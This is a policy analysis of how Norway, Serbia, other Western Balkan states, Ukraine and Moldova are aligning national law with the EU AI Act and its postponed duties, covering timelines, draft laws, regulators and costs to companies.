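Several of the nearly 150 responses to the first consultation were supportive. NIM, the human rights institution, welcomed both the AI Act and the ministry's accompanying proposal to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. Forbrukerrådet (2025), the Norwegian Consumer Council, was pleased that the government wanted to act quickly. It also asked for a general ban on identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, especially for commercial purposes, which would be stricter than the EU's minimum. TEK Norge, which represents the technology industry, also backed the draft's aims in its *Høringssvar* (2025).

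The AI companies that had feared hasty, strict rules were right about the pressure on the EU, which proposed its delay less than two months after the consultation closed. Their fear that Norway would get ahead of the EU has not come true, because Norway has moved too slowly.

Nav supported most of the draft but questioned whether the authorities could make it work. By its count, at least 12 supervisory bodies would have a role if each sector's regulator also supervised AI. It feared that they would interpret the rules differently, and wanted Nkom, the communications authority, to have the power to instruct them. It also approved of letting the government set details in secondary regulations, since nobody knew how the Act would work in practice. Such powers should make later changes easier, because a ministry can revise a regulation without returning to parliament. Norway can use them to organise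 supervision or testing schemes, but not to change duties or dates set by the EU.

Karianne Tung, then the digitalisation minister, went to Brussels in February 2026 to discuss the proposed changes. She said they would directly affect how Norway implemented the Act, and welcomed them because many smaller companies found digital regulation demanding. In May the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and Tung urged Norwegians to comment on them. Her ministry had already asked the AI Office to make the guidelines thorough and practical. Norway therefore had some chance to influence how the EU would apply the Act.

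By September, Torgeir Micaelsen had succeeded Tung. The commentator Haraldsen thought Micaelsen's first task should be an entirely new national AI strategy (*Norge trenger en ny KI-strategi*, 2026). The ministry nevertheless went ahead with its second consultation in October.

Teige reports that the ministry, in its consultation paper, attributes the EU's postponement to unexpected delays in common technical standards, guidance and national supervision. Micaelsen expects the changes to help businesses develop and use AI safely by simplifying requirements and giving them more opportunities to test products. Those expectations are reasonable for companies, but the minister says little about people whom a high-risk system treats unfairly before the duties begin.

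The ministry's explanation also concerns the EU's delay rather than Norway's, which had another cause, the unfinished negotiations on the EEA Agreement. Late summer 2026 was an ambitious date from the start. Meeting it required the two sides to agree on the Commission's role, the Joint Committee to act and the parliaments to give any consent required, all within about 17 months of the announcement.

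### Who has paid for the delay so far

The second consultation takes up ministry staff time and gives the organisations that responded in 2025 another document to read. But most of their earlier comments should still be useful, because the AI Omnibus left much of the Act unchanged.

The authorities have a more mixed record. The Norwegian government set up AI Norway, a centre for guidance and cooperation within the national digitalisation agency, before the country had an AI law. The centre is still useful because companies selling to the EU already need advice about the Act, and its planned sandbox can help them test systems in the meantime. Nkom can do less, because it cannot enforce duties that do not yet exist in Norwegian law. The accreditation body, Norsk akkreditering, also received its role under the Act in March 2025.

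Starting a sandbox early carries a risk. Nav warned that the results of the first projects could become fixed answers while officials' understanding of the law was still immature. It suggested a way to revise them later. The EU's amendments make that advice more useful, since conclusions based on the 2024 text may already need correcting.

The effect on companies depends on where they sell. A Norwegian firm whose chatbot serves customers in Denmark has had to follow the EU's transparency rules since August, while a competitor with only Norwegian customers does not have to. Exporters therefore have compliance costs that domestic firms avoid. This is nearly the opposite of what the government promised in 2025, when Tung spoke of Norway being on "the same starting line" as the EU.

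People in Norway have fewer legal protections from AI than people in the EU. No AI law in Norway requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI or companies to label deepfakes. Norwegian employers are not subject to the Act's ban on using AI to read workers' emotions, which has applied in the EU since February 2025. In October, *Nye KI-regler* (Funderud, 2026) described the ban, which has exceptions, as still to come in Norway.

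When Norway's news agency NTB asked about the delay, Tung said it did not leave AI unregulated. She told Estep that privacy law, the criminal code and copyright law still applied to AI, and that Norway was well prepared because its laws did not depend on a particular technology.

The minister had a point about surveillance at work, but her answer is much weaker for synthetic images. An employer who analyses workers' faces or voices processes personal data and needs a legal basis under the GDPR. Norwegian employment law also limits how employers may monitor staff. But under these laws someone has to show that a particular use was unlawful, while the AI Act bans most emotion recognition at work outright. For synthetic images, privacy law does not require the maker of an image generator to mark its output.

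To close one gap, Norway's parliament has asked the government for a bill to ban the generation and spread of illegal content, including sexual deepfakes, and to consider fines for technology companies that spread manipulated images of people. Norway can legislate on such matters without waiting for the Joint Committee, provided it respects the single market's other rules. The government could also have proposed temporary national versions of other prohibitions, but it would have had to replace them when the Act took effect in Norway.

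### Was Norway lucky to be late?

If the government had kept to its plan and the 2024 Act had become Norwegian law in late summer 2026, Norwegian employers, banks and public bodies could have faced the high-risk duties more than a year before their counterparts in the EU, and without finished standards to follow. Nav, for example, may develop AI systems for assessing people's right to benefits, which the Act treats as high-risk. The EU's postponement would not have applied in Norway until it had been added separately to the EEA Agreement.

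On this reading, the delay spared Norway a lot of wasted effort, as an earlier delay had. Norway once passed a law to store data about everyone's calls and internet use, but had not yet brought it into force when the EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive it implemented.

Being late probably spared Norway some months of confusion and perhaps a short period of stricter rules, but not a full 16 months of them. If Norway had been ready on time, the government would have seen the EU's delay coming from November 2025. It could then have held back its own law, or the Joint Committee could have hurried the amendment through.

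The loss to the public is more certain. Norway went without both the rules the EU delayed and those it never postponed, such as the original prohibitions. Norway's lateness helped companies that make high-risk software, but it left workers without the Act's protection if their employers tried out emotion recognition. The government cannot take much credit for the benefit to companies, because it had wanted to move quickly throughout.

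### Iceland, Liechtenstein and the next deadline

Iceland and Liechtenstein are waiting for the same Joint Committee decision. They too lack the Act's prohibitions and transparency rules.

In Liechtenstein, an EU regulation becomes part of national law when the decision adding it to the agreement takes effect, so the country mainly needs laws on authorities and penalties. Iceland, like Norway, has to pass a law that gives the regulation force. Iceland's constitution has no general provision for transferring powers to international bodies, whereas Norway's parliament can approve certain transfers by a three-quarters majority. Direct supervision by the Commission would therefore be harder for Iceland to accept than an arrangement that left the final decision to ESA or a national authority.

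Liechtenstein has about 40,000 inhabitants and Iceland about 400,000, yet each will need authorities able to supervise AI in fields as different as banking and medical equipment. Both have more to gain than Norway from a single, stable version of the Act, because they have few officials to deal with each amendment.

Representatives of the EU and the three states stressed that it was important to add the AI Act to the EEA Agreement when they met on 27 May 2026. The Joint Committee had not done so by 12 November, when the Norwegian ministry updated the memo on Europalov. The ministry was still assessing adaptations for the Commission's powers over models and had not set a date for the Norwegian law.

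The EU's postponement has given the three states a second chance to start the high-risk duties on the same day as everyone else, 2 December 2027. If they miss that date, a Norwegian maker of hiring software will be treated as an outsider under the EU's high-risk rules and will need a representative in the EU to sell there. Makers of products that require an outside assessment will also be affected, because Norwegian testing bodies cannot join the EU's system under the Act until the Act is in the EEA agreement. A bill in spring 2027 would leave roughly eight months for parliament to pass it and for all three countries to complete the EEA procedure. The 26 decisions that were overdue in April 2026 had each already been at the consent stage alone for more than six months.

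## Serbia and its neighbours: an AI law before EU membership

Serbia has been a candidate for EU membership since 2012 and still has no accession date. Unlike Norway's, its government can copy the AI Act without waiting for a joint committee. Parliament can change the copy at any time.

### What Serbia has promised

Serbia's association agreement with the EU, in force since 2013, contains the usual promise to bring national law gradually into line with EU law. It is older than the AI Act and sets no date for an AI law.

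The accession talks are more specific but have moved slowly. The EU groups negotiating chapters into clusters, and digital policy is in Cluster 3, on competitiveness and inclusive growth. In November 2025 the Commission considered this cluster technically ready to open, according to Newsmax Balkans' *European Commission on Serbia* (2025), but member states had not opened it. Serbia also can't close any chapter until the EU gives it a positive interim assessment on the rule of law, as the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung explains. Montenegro received one in June 2024.

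The Commission reports each autumn on every candidate's progress, and it published the *Serbia 2025 Report* on 4 November 2025. The Serbian news site Mondo quotes the report's finding that Serbia was "moderately prepared" in digital transformation and media. The Commission told Serbia to align its legislation with several EU digital laws, including the AI Act. Fifteen days later it proposed amending the Act, so a Serbian official who followed the recommendation at once would have started work on a text that the Commission was about to propose changing.

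The next round of reports came out on 4 November 2026, more than three months after the amended Act entered into force. Alignment now means matching the amended text, including its later dates. Serbia's overall progress had stalled by then. Tuhina's *Paket proširenja EU* reported, from a draft of the Commission's accompanying communication, that Serbia, Bosnia and Herzegovina and Kosovo had made no progress on the "fundamentals", which include the courts and the rule of law.

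### A bill in a hurry

Serbia adopted its first AI strategy in 2019 and ethical guidelines in 2023, but neither carries penalties. The law professor Šokinjov writes in *Pravni i etički principi regulisanja veštačke inteligencije* that Serbia's strategy for 2025–2030 called for an AI law to be in force by the end of 2027. The science ministry then set up a working group, which includes NALED, to draft the law.

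NALED presented the draft on 11 June 2026. The Montenegrin newspaper Dan's *Srbija bi do kraja godine mogla dobiti prvi zakon o AI* (2026) reported that Serbia could have the law by the end of the year, although the working group had met only once. Irena Đorđević Šušić, who heads NALED's innovation unit, said the draft was essentially a copy of the European act and that the EU would have to approve the final version. She also said the EU might soon amend its act because AI develops so fast. Parliament and the Council had already agreed on the amendments five weeks before the presentation, and Parliament approved them five days after it.

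In August Marija Gnjatović, a state secretary at the science ministry, said the law would pass by December. But on 6 October the weekly Vreme's *Veštačka inteligencija po srpskoj meri* reported that the ministry still had no official draft, only a "working version", and that elections were approaching. The government then had less than three months to consult the public, obtain the EU's view and get a bill through parliament. Public consultation on a data protection bill that summer had alone taken six weeks. Adoption by the end of December therefore looked unlikely.

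The December target comes from an EU funding programme. Under the Growth Plan for the Western Balkans, the EU pays governments in the region as they complete agreed reforms. Up to €1.58 billion is available to Serbia until the end of 2027, according to the Government of Serbia. Vreme reports that Serbia must pass the AI law and other measures by the end of 2026 to receive the money. Neither the association agreement nor the accession talks set a deadline for the law.

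Serbia would not lose the money immediately if it missed the deadline. *Reform Agenda Update* (2026), by the Belgrade think tank CEP, explains that a missed reform goes into a grace period, after which Serbia can lose the funds linked to it. The funding agreement, published by the Serbian Ministry of Finance, sets 31 December 2027 as the final date for meeting the payment conditions. Serbia could therefore have up to another year, which would take it to the date in its own strategy.

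Serbia has already missed many of these deadlines. The Intersectoral Working Group for the Reform Agenda Monitoring, a coalition of independent monitors, examined 34 reforms due by the end of 2025 and judged that Serbia had completed six (*First Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Reform Agenda*, 2026). The EU has responded by paying less. In one round Serbia received €57 million, half of what it could have received, according to Mondo.

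The monitors also found that the six completed reforms consisted almost entirely of technical changes to legislation or numerical targets. None substantively improved the courts, the media or the rule of law. An AI law copied from the EU's would fit this pattern, since a ministry can finish it without giving up any power. The deadline also encourages the ministry to use the text it already has, even if it is out of date.

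### What the working draft takes from the AI Act

The most detailed public account of the draft is NALED's *Zakon o veštačkoj inteligenciji*, a summary written when the working group had met once. NALED warns that the text may still change.

| Point | AI Act as amended | Serbian working draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI systems and general-purpose models | The same, with "agents" as a third category |
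| Banned practices | Nine, on the Commission's count | Eight, matching the 2024 text |
| High-risk uses | Eight areas in Annex III | Much the same areas, plus healthcare |
| Checks before sale | Providers assess most Annex III systems themselves | Self-assessment for some systems, an accredited body for the most sensitive; the new AI Agency confirms conformity |
| General-purpose models | Only makers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission | All makers must register their models with the Agency |
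| Supervisor | National authorities and the AI Office | The Agency, with the science ministry, inspectors and the data protection commissioner |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7 percent of turnover | 2 million dinars, about €17,000 |
| Start of high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (products) | Companies have 12 months from the law's entry into force |
| Systems already on the market | Mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly | Must comply within the same 12 months |

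The list of bans shows that the draft follows the Act as it stood before the AI Omnibus. The list includes the eight original bans but not the newer one on sexual images made without consent, which Parliament and the Council had both backed since March 2026. The ministry could fix this by adding one article, and the EU may ask for that when it reviews the text.

The draft's start dates depend on when Serbia passes the law, so the EU's postponement does not affect them. If parliament passed the law in the last days of December 2026, companies would have until early January 2028 to comply, about a month after the Annex III duties start in the EU. If parliament had passed the same law in early 2026, Serbian companies would have had to comply most of a year before their EU competitors.

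Healthcare rules would still take effect at different times in Serbia and the EU. In the EU, most medical AI is high-risk because it falls under the law on medical devices, and the duties for such systems start in August 2028. The Serbian draft directly lists diagnosis, screening, triage and support for clinical decisions as high-risk uses. If Serbia adopted the law in December 2026, a Serbian maker of X-ray-reading software would have to meet the duties about seven months before a competitor in Austria.

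The draft is also stricter than the AI Act on older systems. According to NALED's summary, companies must make existing systems comply within 12 months, whereas the EU exempts most of them. If the Agency enforces the law, a rejected job applicant in Novi Sad could therefore have protections in 2029 that an applicant in Vienna lacks.

New systems may face more difficulty at first. The ministry has nine months to write the detailed rules, and the Agency has 12 months to open its register and get the first assessment bodies accredited. A company that launches a high-risk product before then could need a certificate that nobody can yet issue. The EU postponed its own requirements partly because of this problem, and the Serbian draft would recreate it on a smaller scale unless the final text gives new systems the same grace period.

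The fines are too low to deter a large company. The EU's fixed maximum of €35 million is about 2,000 times the highest Serbian fine, and breaching the technical duties for high-risk systems would cost at most 1 million dinars, or about €8,500. Serbian law usually caps fines for such offences by companies at 2 million dinars, so the drafters may have had little choice. But the Agency could also order a system off the market or ban it permanently, which would hurt a company much more.

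Serbia would require makers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least ten years, whereas the AI Act requires at least six months for logs and ten years only for documentation. Foreign makers would need a legal representative in Serbia. NALED's summary mentions no shortcut for products that have already passed an EU assessment, so a German company could face the same duplication in Serbia that a Serbian company faces in Germany.

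### Can the Agency be independent?

Ana Toskić Cvetinović of Partners Serbia, a civil society organisation, told Vreme that the working version looks almost copied from the EU's Act but leaves out the parts that matter most in Serbia. The government would appoint the Agency's director and approve its budget, so in her view the Agency "would in no way be independent". She also says the working version omits the roles the Act gives to civil society and academics, and some safeguards for sensitive data such as health and welfare records.

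Her criticism of the Agency is convincing. The riskiest uses of AI on the draft's list include policing, border control and welfare, where the user is usually the state. An agency that depends on the government for its money and leadership would have to stop that government from using a system. The data protection commissioner, one of the other supervisors, could help, but according to NALED the Agency has the main powers.

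Toskić Cvetinović also objects to the exemption for defence. The AI Act excludes military and national security uses partly because these are matters for member states. She rightly argues that this reason does not apply to Serbia, which is itself a state, and she points to press reports about a drone factory in Belgrade built in cooperation with Israel. But EU members are not obliged to regulate military AI either, so copying the exemption would not leave Serbians worse off than people in a member state that has no such rules. A bigger danger is that the final law could define "security", which appears beside "military" in NALED's summary, broadly enough to exempt police systems as well.

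The justice ministry is revising the data protection law at the same time. According to the lawyer Mijatovic in *Serbia's draft Personal Data Protection Law*, the ministry published a draft on 30 July 2026 that would expand the law from 102 to 175 articles and add rules on AI. Toskić Cvetinović says the draft would restrict people's rights when someone processes their data for AI. People could therefore lose protection under the data protection law while gaining it under the AI law.

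### Why a Serbian company has to comply twice

Krivokapić and Muftić advise leaving the supervision of general-purpose models to the Commission, but the working draft would require every maker of such a model to register it with the Agency and keep documentation on its training and testing. The draft also has a separate category for models with systemic risk. If a large American developer declined to register, the Agency would have to either block a product that many Serbians use or ignore the breach.

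Serbia also has no seat on the European AI Board. The Agency could follow the Board's opinions and the Commission's guidelines, but it would have no part in writing them.

For companies, the bigger obstacle is that the EU does not recognise Serbian assessments. Suppose a Belgrade firm makes software that ranks job applicants. For the Serbian market, the firm would assess the software, obtain the Agency's confirmation and enter the product in the Serbian register. To sell it in Croatia once the high-risk duties apply, the firm would also have to appoint a representative in the EU, sign an EU declaration of conformity, add the CE mark and register in the EU's database.

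The firm can use the same risk analysis, data checks and technical file in Serbia and the EU, as long as the two laws have the same requirements. EU law also lets makers of hiring software assess it themselves. The firm's extra costs would be mainly the representative, legal advice and a second registration. These would be harder for a start-up to afford than for a large company, but they should not keep a good product out of the EU.

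A company that makes AI for reading medical scans has a bigger problem, because EU law usually requires an outside assessment of such products. A laboratory accredited in Serbia cannot do this assessment as a notified body unless Serbia and the EU have an agreement allowing it, and they have none for AI. The company would have to pay for one assessment in Serbia and another in the EU, perhaps against different versions of the rules.

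Every amendment Serbia does not copy makes this duplication more expensive, because the company can reuse less of its work. For instance, if a product were high-risk only under the old definition of a safety component, the company would do the full set of checks just for its home market, which is usually the smaller one.

Krivokapić and Muftić propose that the EU negotiate agreements with each Western Balkan country on parts of its digital law before accession. They cite the Commission's 2026 recommendation to negotiate such agreements on mobile roaming. For AI, an agreement that recognised Serbian testing bodies would remove the most expensive duplication. In return, the EU would want Serbia to keep up with every amendment, as the EEA states must, and to have a regulator it could trust. A roaming agreement is much easier, because a phone company's prices are simpler to check than a medical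 AI system.

### Montenegro, Albania and North Macedonia

Montenegro may join the EU within a few years, but it has done less than Serbia to write an AI law. By 4 November 2026 it had provisionally closed 21 negotiating chapters, and it could close the rest by the end of the year if member states agree, according to The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* (2026). Work on its accession treaty was well under way.

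Yet the country had not adopted even an AI strategy when the Western Balkans Info Hub surveyed the region in *Integrating the Western Balkans into Europe's AI and Science Ecosystem*. In 2025 the country's government and the UN Development Programme published an assessment of the public administration's readiness for AI. The assessment is meant to inform a first strategy.

For Montenegro this is less of a problem than it seems, because the AI Act itself will apply there once the country joins the EU, making a Montenegrin copy redundant. Montenegro mainly needs to have authorities, penalties and testing bodies ready on time. According to the European Commission, it closed the accession chapter on the free movement of goods on 6 November. That chapter covers the general system of product checks on which the AI Act relies, so Montenegro has already prepared some of what it needs.

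The EU's postponement of the Annex III duties also helps Montenegro, whose government hopes to join in 2028. Its authorities would start applying those duties soon after other countries' regulators, who under the original dates would already have had well over a year's experience with them. If accession slips by several years, though, Montenegrins will spend that time without the Act's prohibitions or its rules on chatbots.

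Albania uses AI in government more than the others do. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama gave Diella, the virtual assistant in the country's e-government service, the title of minister, with responsibility for public procurement. Annex III does not list procurement, so the high-risk rules might not apply to Diella even if Albania were already a member. The government also plans AI tools that track pupils' progress and adapt exercises to each pupil, and guidelines for using ChatGPT in education. Some tools for assessing pupils would be high-risk in the EU, so Albania may be buying systems now that will need checking when it joins.

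The Commission gave Montenegro, Albania, Moldova and Ukraine one-year "indicative roadmaps" in November 2026. *Montenegro and Albania make strong progress, while others stagnate* (2026), European Western Balkans' account of the reports, places Montenegro and Albania well ahead of the rest of the region.

North Macedonia is among the countries that stagnated. Its AI policy has focused on computing power and support for business. The EU has chosen the country's Vezilka project, at the university in Skopje, as one of the "antennas" that give researchers and companies remote access to European supercomputers. Serbia is to have one too. These projects are useful whatever happens to the AI Act.

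A candidate country can avoid much of the risk of copying EU law too early by delaying the new law until accession, as Serbia plans to do with VAT. The finance ministry put a VAT bill out for consultation in June 2026, and it is to take effect only on the day Serbia joins the EU, according to CE Report's *Serbia launches public debate on draft VAT law linked to EU accession* (2026). Until then Serbia will keep its existing VAT law. If an AI law also waited for accession, Serbia would have no AI law in force for perhaps a decade, so this approach suits Montenegro but not Serbia.

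### Legislate now or wait?

The best reason to legislate early is that people in Serbia have little protection from AI today. Data protection law covers some uses, but Đorđević Šušić said in June that Serbia has no legally binding sanctions for the improper use of AI. A ban on emotion recognition in schools would help pupils once it was enforced, even if Serbia never joined the EU.

Building a regulator also takes time. The Agency will need people who can read a technical file and question a supplier, and they will learn much of this on the job. Krivokapić and Muftić argue that candidates should build this capacity alongside the rules instead of waiting for them to take effect.

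Credibility with the EU is a weaker reason. In June 2026, the European Parliament's foreign affairs committee concluded that Serbia's progress towards membership had halted because of democratic backsliding and its failure to reform the rule of law (Stanicek, 2026, *2025 Commission report on Serbia*). An AI law is unlikely to change that judgement, especially if it gives the main supervisory powers to a government-controlled agency. The law may still bring in some Growth Plan money.

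But Serbia has few people to do the work. The Western Balkans Info Hub calls skills and talent the region's most binding constraint, and the Agency would have to compete for staff against companies that pay better. Krivokapić and Muftić, who favour selective early alignment, warn that complex duties can overload weak institutions and set back reforms already under way. At a NALED event, Neda Trifunović of the start-up Reputeo said that too much regulation without incentives could slow innovation.

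Serbia risks having to redo some of its work, though less than it might appear. Updating the draft to match the AI Omnibus would require the ministry to add the ban on sexual images, narrow the definition of a safety component and decide whether to adopt the smaller relief measures for companies. This would take a few lawyers weeks if they did it before the bill goes to parliament. Later changes would require a new bill, another consultation and another vote, and the EU is likely to amend its rules again before Serbia joins.

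A shorter law would avoid most of this. Serbia could start with the prohibitions, the duty to disclose chatbots and synthetic images, and an agency whose director the government cannot choose alone. The EU has added to its prohibitions without weakening them, and they do not depend on unfinished technical standards. The duties for high-risk systems could follow once European standards exist and the agency has staff who understand them. Serbia would have to persuade the Commission that such a law meets the Growth Plan's condition, and the government would have to accept a regulator that could rule against it.

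## Ukraine and Moldova: alignment in stages

Ukraine and Moldova became candidates for EU membership in June 2022, ten years after Serbia. Ukraine has also promised a law modelled on the AI Act, but it chose to start with voluntary tools and legislate once companies and officials had some practice. It therefore had no AI law to revise or enforce when the EU amended the Act in July 2026.

### Tools first, a law later

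Ukraine's digital ministry presented its plan in October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act. The announcement, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Artificial intelligence regulation in Ukraine* (2023), calls the approach "bottom-up": the state would first help companies prepare, and parliament would pass the law afterwards. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine* (2024) set aside two to three years for preparation and described the main tools:

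- a set of questions for rating a product's impact on human rights as low, medium or high
- a sandbox in which experts check products against the EU's rules before Ukraine has rules of its own
- a legal advice platform for companies that don't get into the sandbox
- voluntary labels that describe a system's training data, algorithms and possible outputs
- guidelines for fields such as the media, and voluntary codes of conduct

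The ministry's reasons were mostly practical. It thought a law would achieve little without a regulator that could quickly order companies to stop a violation, and it considered funding for one "extremely unlikely in times of war". It noted that Britain planned to spend £10 million just to prepare its existing regulators for AI. It also saw little point in writing rules that differed from the EU's. Of 219 AI companies in a survey of the Ukrainian industry, 125 had their headquarters abroad, and any company selling to the EU would have to follow the Act anyway.

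The white paper advised Ukraine to "learn from other people's mistakes, not your own", but it set a timetable on the assumption that the EU's text would be settled once adopted. A chart on the *Regulation* page of Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation shows the EU adopting its law between 2024 and 2026 and Ukraine developing its own by 2026. The white paper proposed that drafting start as soon as the EU gave its final approval. In one possible timeline, the Ukrainian law would cover 20 percent of the Act in 2026 and 50 percent in 2027. The ministry did not plan for the EU to amend the Act before the Act's main duties began. The long preparation period still protected Ukraine, because it was due to end between mid-2026 and mid-2027, just as the amendments arrived.

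In its first year, Ukraine's sandbox received 90 applications, and 23 experts audited 15 AI products, according to Sud.ua's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026). Fourteen companies, including Grammarly and SoftServe, have founded an organisation for the ethical use of AI. Fifteen audits is a small number for a country with more than 240 AI companies, but a future regulator could use the experts' experience.

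Ukraine has also gained a place in the EU's discussions, which Serbia lacks. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation reports that the country attended its first high-level meeting of the European AI Board as an observer in October 2025 (*Ukraine joins the European AI Board*, 2025). Its officials can follow and take part in the debate about how to apply the Act.

### What Ukraine has promised the EU

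EU officials met their Ukrainian and Moldovan counterparts in April 2024 and, according to the white paper, told them not to leave AI unregulated until accession. They said each country should write the Act into national law early and have a competent supervisor in place on the day it joins the EU. They also said that the Council of Europe's AI convention, which Ukraine signed in 2025 subject to ratification by parliament, was no substitute for the Act. But the EU set no dates for the copied provisions to take effect, so each country could phase in its law.

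The promises became more specific in 2026. In March the Commission gave Ukraine its conditions for every negotiating cluster, as Sud.ua's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026) reports. On 1 April the government approved a national programme for adapting Ukrainian law to the EU's. Taras Kachka, the deputy prime minister for European integration, explained both to parliament's digital committee on 30 June, as transcribed in the Верховна Рада's *Стенограма засідання Комітету Верховної Ради України з питань цифрової трансформації* (2026).

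Kachka said that Chapter 10, on digital policy, has two benchmarks. Ukraine must align its legislation on AI and several other subjects, and it must show that it has the administrative capacity to enforce that legislation. The target for the AI law is December 2028. Another official told the committee that Ukraine could pass a law sooner, but that it first had to create an institution and hire and train people.

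Other official documents give other dates.

| Document | Promise | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry's roadmap | Develop a law like the AI Act | 2023–2026 |
| White paper, June 2024 | Cover 20 percent of the Act, then 50 percent | 2026, then 2027 |
| Government action plan, May 2025 | Ministry sends a bill to the Cabinet | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Ministry's statement, October 2025 | Adopt EU standards in legislation | By 2030 |
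| National programme, April 2026 | AI law | December 2028 |

These dates are partly compatible, since a bill can reach the Cabinet two years before a law is ready. But despite the white paper's promise of predictability, a company planning for the law could reasonably expect it in any year from 2026 to 2030.

The drafting began late, with a working group of more than 100 people first meeting at the parliamentary committee in June 2026. A draft law, *Проєкт Закону України «Про штучний інтелект»* (2026), had appeared on a legal website a month earlier, but that group did not write it. In September the ministry was still discussing with companies how to draft the legislation, according to the IT Ukraine Association (2026).

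One advantage of the 2028 target is that Ukrainian drafters could use a text that companies and regulators had already tried. By then both sets of high-risk duties should have started in the EU, and the Commission should have reported on whether to change the areas in Annex III.

It fits less well with the accession timetable. In the scenario Kachka called more realistic, Ukraine closes all its chapters and signs its accession treaty in 2028, then joins in 2030. He also said the EU wants new institutions to show results. A regulator created by a law passed in December 2028 could hardly show any before the negotiators closed the chapter. Ukraine would have to pass the law sooner, which Kachka said would be welcome, or persuade the EU to accept a regulator that had barely started work.

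Ukraine has also not chosen the regulator. The government would like to expand NKEK, the telecommunications regulator, into a single digital authority, and is willing to consider having it regulate AI too. This could save money and scarce staff. In *Парламентське дослідження щодо законодавчого регулювання використання технологій штучного інтелекту*, parliament's Research Service prefers one coordinating centre alongside an independent data protection authority and the existing sector regulators. Its model is better suited to overseeing face recognition and automated decisions about people, where a telecommunications regulator has little experience.

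### How Ukrainians read the EU's delay

Stanislav Yukhymenko of the Institute for Economic Research and Policy Consulting, a Kyiv think tank, welcomed the delay in January 2026. European Pravda's *What regulatory changes in AI should Ukraine prepare for?* (2026) quotes his view that Ukraine can now implement the Act "without haste, taking business needs into account". He estimated that if 10 to 15 percent of Ukrainian AI companies built high-risk systems, the industry's total costs could reach tens of millions of euros over three to five years. That share would be roughly 24 to 36 companies, and if they bore most of the cost, each could pay around a million euros, a large sum in a market worth about $420 million a year.

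Ukrainian companies that export to the EU benefit from the delay through EU law, regardless of what Ukraine's parliament does. A slower Ukrainian law helps companies that sell within Ukraine.

In *Regulation of artificial intelligence*, the lawyers Kozhukhar and Petrenko (2026) give uncertainty about the EU's amendments as one reason for Ukraine's gradual approach. This uncertainty cannot have been an original reason, because the ministry published the white paper 17 months before the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, but it may be a reason for keeping to the plan.

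At the June hearing, MP Kira Rudyk asked Kachka whether Commission officials now admitted that the Act went too far. She wanted a Ukrainian law that would spare local companies the same limits. Kachka replied that overregulation was more Ukraine's problem than the EU's, since a candidate must meet as many of the EU's requirements as it can. He had received no clear signal that the EU would require less. He expected the EU's omnibus laws to replace some rules with others, because existing rules are hard to give up.

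The final text of the AI Omnibus largely supports his view, because it kept the Act's structure. The EU will probably not abandon the Act, so the Ukrainian government has little reason to wait for it to do so.

Another MP, Viktoria Podhorna, worried that a law due in 2028 would already be out of date by then. She suggested going beyond the EU's text on matters such as disinformation and job losses, and changing Ukrainian law at the same time as the EU changes its own. In reply, Kachka called the Act a "facade" and advised the committee to start with the rules beneath it on data protection, consumer protection and fundamental rights, which change more slowly. The Ukrainian model could then differ in detail as long as it fitted the EU's "socket".

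This is sensible advice for drafters, but it won't satisfy the EU by itself, because the Act's exact text will apply from the day Ukraine joins. Regulators in Kyiv and Warsaw could agree on every principle and still disagree about whether a product is high-risk.

The public had less reliable information. On 8 June the news site Ekonomichna Pravda published *Щось пішло не так. Перше у світі регулювання штучного інтелекту відтерміновують* ("Something went wrong. The world's first regulation of artificial intelligence is being postponed"). It reported that the EU would postpone the deadline by 16 months for both high-risk systems and limited-risk ones such as chatbots, but the transparency rules for chatbots took effect on 2 August. A Ukrainian company with EU customers that relied on the article could have broken the law while believing it had until December 2027 to comply.

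### When the list of EU laws goes out of date

The association agreements that Ukraine and Moldova signed with the EU in 2014 are more detailed than Serbia's. Their annexes list individual EU acts, often with a deadline for adopting each one. The original lists could not include the AI Act because it came a decade later. Ukraine made its promise on AI in the accession talks instead.

A list of this kind goes out of date when the EU replaces an act, because the annex still names the old one until the two sides agree to update it. In the meantime, a government can meet its obligation by copying a law the EU has already replaced.

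This happened in telecommunications. Ukraine's annex listed a set of EU directives from 2002. In December 2018 the EU replaced the main ones with a single law, the European Electronic Communications Code, and gave its members two years to adopt it. Ukraine's parliament passed a law based on the Code in December 2020, before the two sides updated the annex in 2021. If Ukraine had followed the original list, it would have had to pass a second law to adopt the Code.

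Roaming gave Ukraine a practical reason to keep up with EU rules. The two sides added the EU's roaming rules to the annex in 2023, and on 1 January 2026 Ukraine and Moldova joined the EU's roaming area, which lets their residents use their phones in the EU without extra charges. Membership carries a continuing duty, and Kachka told the committee that the roaming decision requires full compliance and that Ukraine still has some catching up to do.

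Ukraine's national programme schedules a law on faster networks and another on open internet access for the end of 2026, and full adoption of the Code for the end of 2027. Some radio frequency rules can wait until two years after martial law ends, because the armed forces use the same spectrum. The Commission proposed in January 2026 to replace the Code with a Digital Networks Act, so Ukraine may finish adopting the Code shortly before the EU repeals it.

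Adopting an AI law would bring Ukraine no immediate benefit comparable to cheap roaming. It would not remove any checks for a company selling to Germany, so neither the industry nor the public would notice an immediate loss if parliament fell behind on an amendment. An accession benchmark does have one advantage over an annex. It refers to EU law in general, so it covers the AI Omnibus without anyone having to update a list. But Ukraine cannot learn from the benchmark what it will have to match in 2028.

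### Moldova has fewer people to do the work

The EU gave Moldova the same message in April 2024, but Moldova has only about 2.4 million inhabitants and a much smaller administration than Ukraine's. Its economy and digital ministry published a white paper on data and AI in 2024, and Moldova signed the Council of Europe's AI convention that September, some months before Ukraine did.

Ukraine is trying to produce AI as well as use it. It is developing a national language model, Syaivo, with the phone company Kyivstar, and working with the chipmaker NVIDIA on computing infrastructure. Moldova is more likely to buy AI systems from abroad, so its officials would mostly need to check foreign suppliers' documents and supervise the public bodies and companies that use them. A sandbox like Ukraine's would probably have few Moldovan products to test.

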